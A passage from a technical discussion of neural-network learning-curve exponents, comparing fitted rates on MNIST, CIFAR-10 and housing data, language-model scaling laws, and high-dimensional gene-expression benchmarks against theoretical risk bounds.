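$$c_1+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_2+\frac{\beta}{n},$$

choosing the positive constants by least squares. There were nine combinations of data and network:

- three networks each on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images of the same size (one hidden layer, several hidden layers, and convolutional)
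- a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10
- a network with five hidden layers on California house prices, with 8 inputs and up to 15,000 training examples

The image samples grew in steps of 500 and the housing samples in steps of 200. The curve with $1/\sqrt n$ fitted better in all nine cases.

This is weaker support for the exponent 1/2 than it seems, because the comparison included only two exponents. Golestaneh and colleagues did not fit the exponent itself, and they give no residuals or confidence intervals. To calculate what the comparison would show for other exponents, we assume that the error is exactly a constant plus a multiple of $n^{-\gamma}$, at sample sizes from 500 to 60,000 in steps of 500. The table gives the share of the variation that each curve would account for.

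| True exponent γ | Curve with $1/\sqrt n$ | Curve with $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 96% | 97% |
| 1.00 | 88% | 100% |

The $1/\sqrt n$ curve thus fits better than the $1/n$ curve for every true exponent up to about 0.7, and it appears to fit very well even when the true exponent is 0.25. The experiments are good evidence against $1/n$ on these data sets, but they do not distinguish an exponent of 1/2 from the exponents 1/4 and 1/3 that Klusowski and Barron first proved.

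Such curves also cannot confirm a minimax lower bound, which concerns the hardest target in a class, so an error that falls as 1/n on one data set would not contradict the bound. MNIST labels contain little noise, and for noise-free data with a target of fixed norm the theory allows squared error to fall almost as 1/n. If the slower rate on MNIST is real, something other than label noise must cause it, such as a norm that grows with n, imperfect training or the different measure of error.

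### Exponents of large language models

Language models give much longer learning curves. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, uses the standard definition of the learning-curve exponent β, under which the error falls as $n^{-\beta}$. For language models, researchers usually fit the loss as

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_\infty+\frac{A}{p^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{n^{\beta}},$$

where p is the parameter count, n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and $\mathcal L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β = 0.28 in 2022 from the experiments behind their model Chinchilla. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted data reconstructed from that paper's plots and got 0.37. So even for essentially the same experiments, the exponent depends noticeably on the fitting method.

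Both values are below 1/2, but they don't refute the risk bounds, partly because the bounds concern squared error and the language-model loss is cross-entropy. When a model predicts whether an event will happen, the excess cross-entropy is at least twice the squared error of the predicted probability, and it can be far larger for rare events. If an event has probability 0.001 and the model predicts 0.0001, the squared error is 0.0000008, while the excess cross-entropy is 0.0014, about 1,700 times as much. As a model learns rare facts and phrases, its cross-entropy can therefore fall more slowly than its squared error.

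The proved rate also holds for a fixed norm, and language may have no fixed norm. Barron and Klusowski's penalised bound covers this case, since it allows any target and charges for both the approximation error and the norm of the approximating network. Suppose that the best network with path norm V has a squared approximation error of $V^{-a}$. Ignoring logarithms, depth and constants, the bound is

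$$\min_V\Big\{V^{-a}+\frac{V}{\sqrt n}\Big\},$$

which is of order $n^{-a/(2a+2)}$. The exponent is below 1/2 for every finite a, and the best V grows as $n^{1/(2a+2)}$.

If we treat the language-model exponents as squared-error exponents, this formula gives $a \approx 1.3$ and a norm that grows as $n^{0.22}$ for β = 0.28, and $a \approx 2.8$ and a norm that grows as $n^{0.13}$ for β = 0.37. With 100 times as much text, the norm would then have to be 2.8 or 1.8 times as large, respectively. Under this interpretation, there is always more detail to learn, and each additional detail requires larger weights.

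That reading of the exponent is one of several that fit. Favero relates learning curves to the structure of the data. In very wide convolutional networks, the error can fall quickly despite a high input dimension if the target depends on small neighbourhoods of the input, because the network adapts to their size. For data generated by a simple grammar, the number of examples needed grows only as a power of the dimension. These accounts predict exponents from neighbourhood size or the levels of the grammar, without using a weight norm.

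The language-model curves also do little to explain why risk can be small when dimension exceeds sample size. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, so it is not overparameterised in the sense of p > n. Its input dimension d is also smaller than its sample size. If we represent each of 2,048 preceding tokens by indicators for a vocabulary of 32,000, d is about 66 million.

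### Data with more inputs than examples

In the experiments of Lei and Xie, d/n is about 0.08 on MNIST and 0.10 on CIFAR-10. In the housing data of Golestaneh and colleagues, d/n is 0.0005 at the full sample size. Their CIFAR-10 curves may include a short range of sample sizes with d > n, since each image has 3,072 inputs and the sample size grew in steps of 500. But neighbouring pixels are so strongly correlated that the number of inputs overstates the difficulty.

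Gene-expression data are a better test. In 2005, Statnikov and colleagues compared classifiers on 11 cancer data sets with 50 to 308 patients and 2,308 to 15,009 genes. Support vector machines, which separate categories by a boundary with a wide margin, predicted better than neural networks, often by a large amount. Statnikov, Wang and Aliferis later compared classifiers on 22 data sets and found that support vector machines also usually beat random forests, which average many decision trees. The neural networks of 2005 lacked many later improvements in training, so the first result may not hold for modern networks.

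In 2020, Smith and colleagues compared methods on 24 classification tasks and 26 survival tasks based on gene activity. They also tried deep networks that had first learned general features from large collections of gene-activity data without outcome labels, but these features did not consistently improve the results. Linear or logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights was the best choice overall.

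The winning method penalizes squared weights, which spreads weight over many correlated genes, whereas the logarithmic rates are most useful when few inputs matter. Smith and colleagues also found that methods combining many genes consistently beat predictions from single genes. The success of such methods with d > n therefore seems to come from inputs that vary together along a limited number of directions. These comparisons do not measure whether the sum of the weights' absolute values is small, which is a separate property.

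Small samples make any single comparison unreliable. If a classifier has a true error rate of 20 percent and we test it on 20 patients, the standard error is 9 percentage points. If we test it on all 70 patients in a typical study, the standard error is still about 5 points. Detecting a difference of a few points between a network and a sparse linear model therefore requires many data sets.

TabPFN, a network trained in advance on a vast number of artificial data sets, takes a new table as input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training. The version published in early 2025 was designed for up to 10,000 examples and 500 inputs, which is too few inputs for most gene-expression studies. A later extension, TabPFN-Wide, handles tens of thousands of inputs after additional training on wide artificial tables. The sample size in the risk bounds counts only the examples in the new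 table, so the bounds do not account for what such a model learned beforehand. If it predicts well from 70 patients, much of that accuracy may come from the artificial data.

To test the dependence on the logarithm of the dimension, we would keep the sample and the target fixed and add irrelevant inputs. With 1,000 examples, independent normal inputs and a target equal to one of them, going from 2,000 inputs to 200,000 raises $\sqrt{\log d}$, and therefore the bound for the exact minimiser, by 27 percent. For gradient descent on a fully connected network, the lower bound on the risk, 1 − n/d, rises from 0.50 to 0.995, which is almost the risk of always predicting zero.

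An experiment that separates the two predictions would need d well above n, several values of d over a wide range, and a comparison with the Lasso, whose error should rise only with the logarithm of d. The experiments of E and colleagues and of Grinsztajn and colleagues come close to this design. But E and colleagues compared only how fast the error fell with n at each dimension, and Grinsztajn and colleagues had far more examples than inputs.
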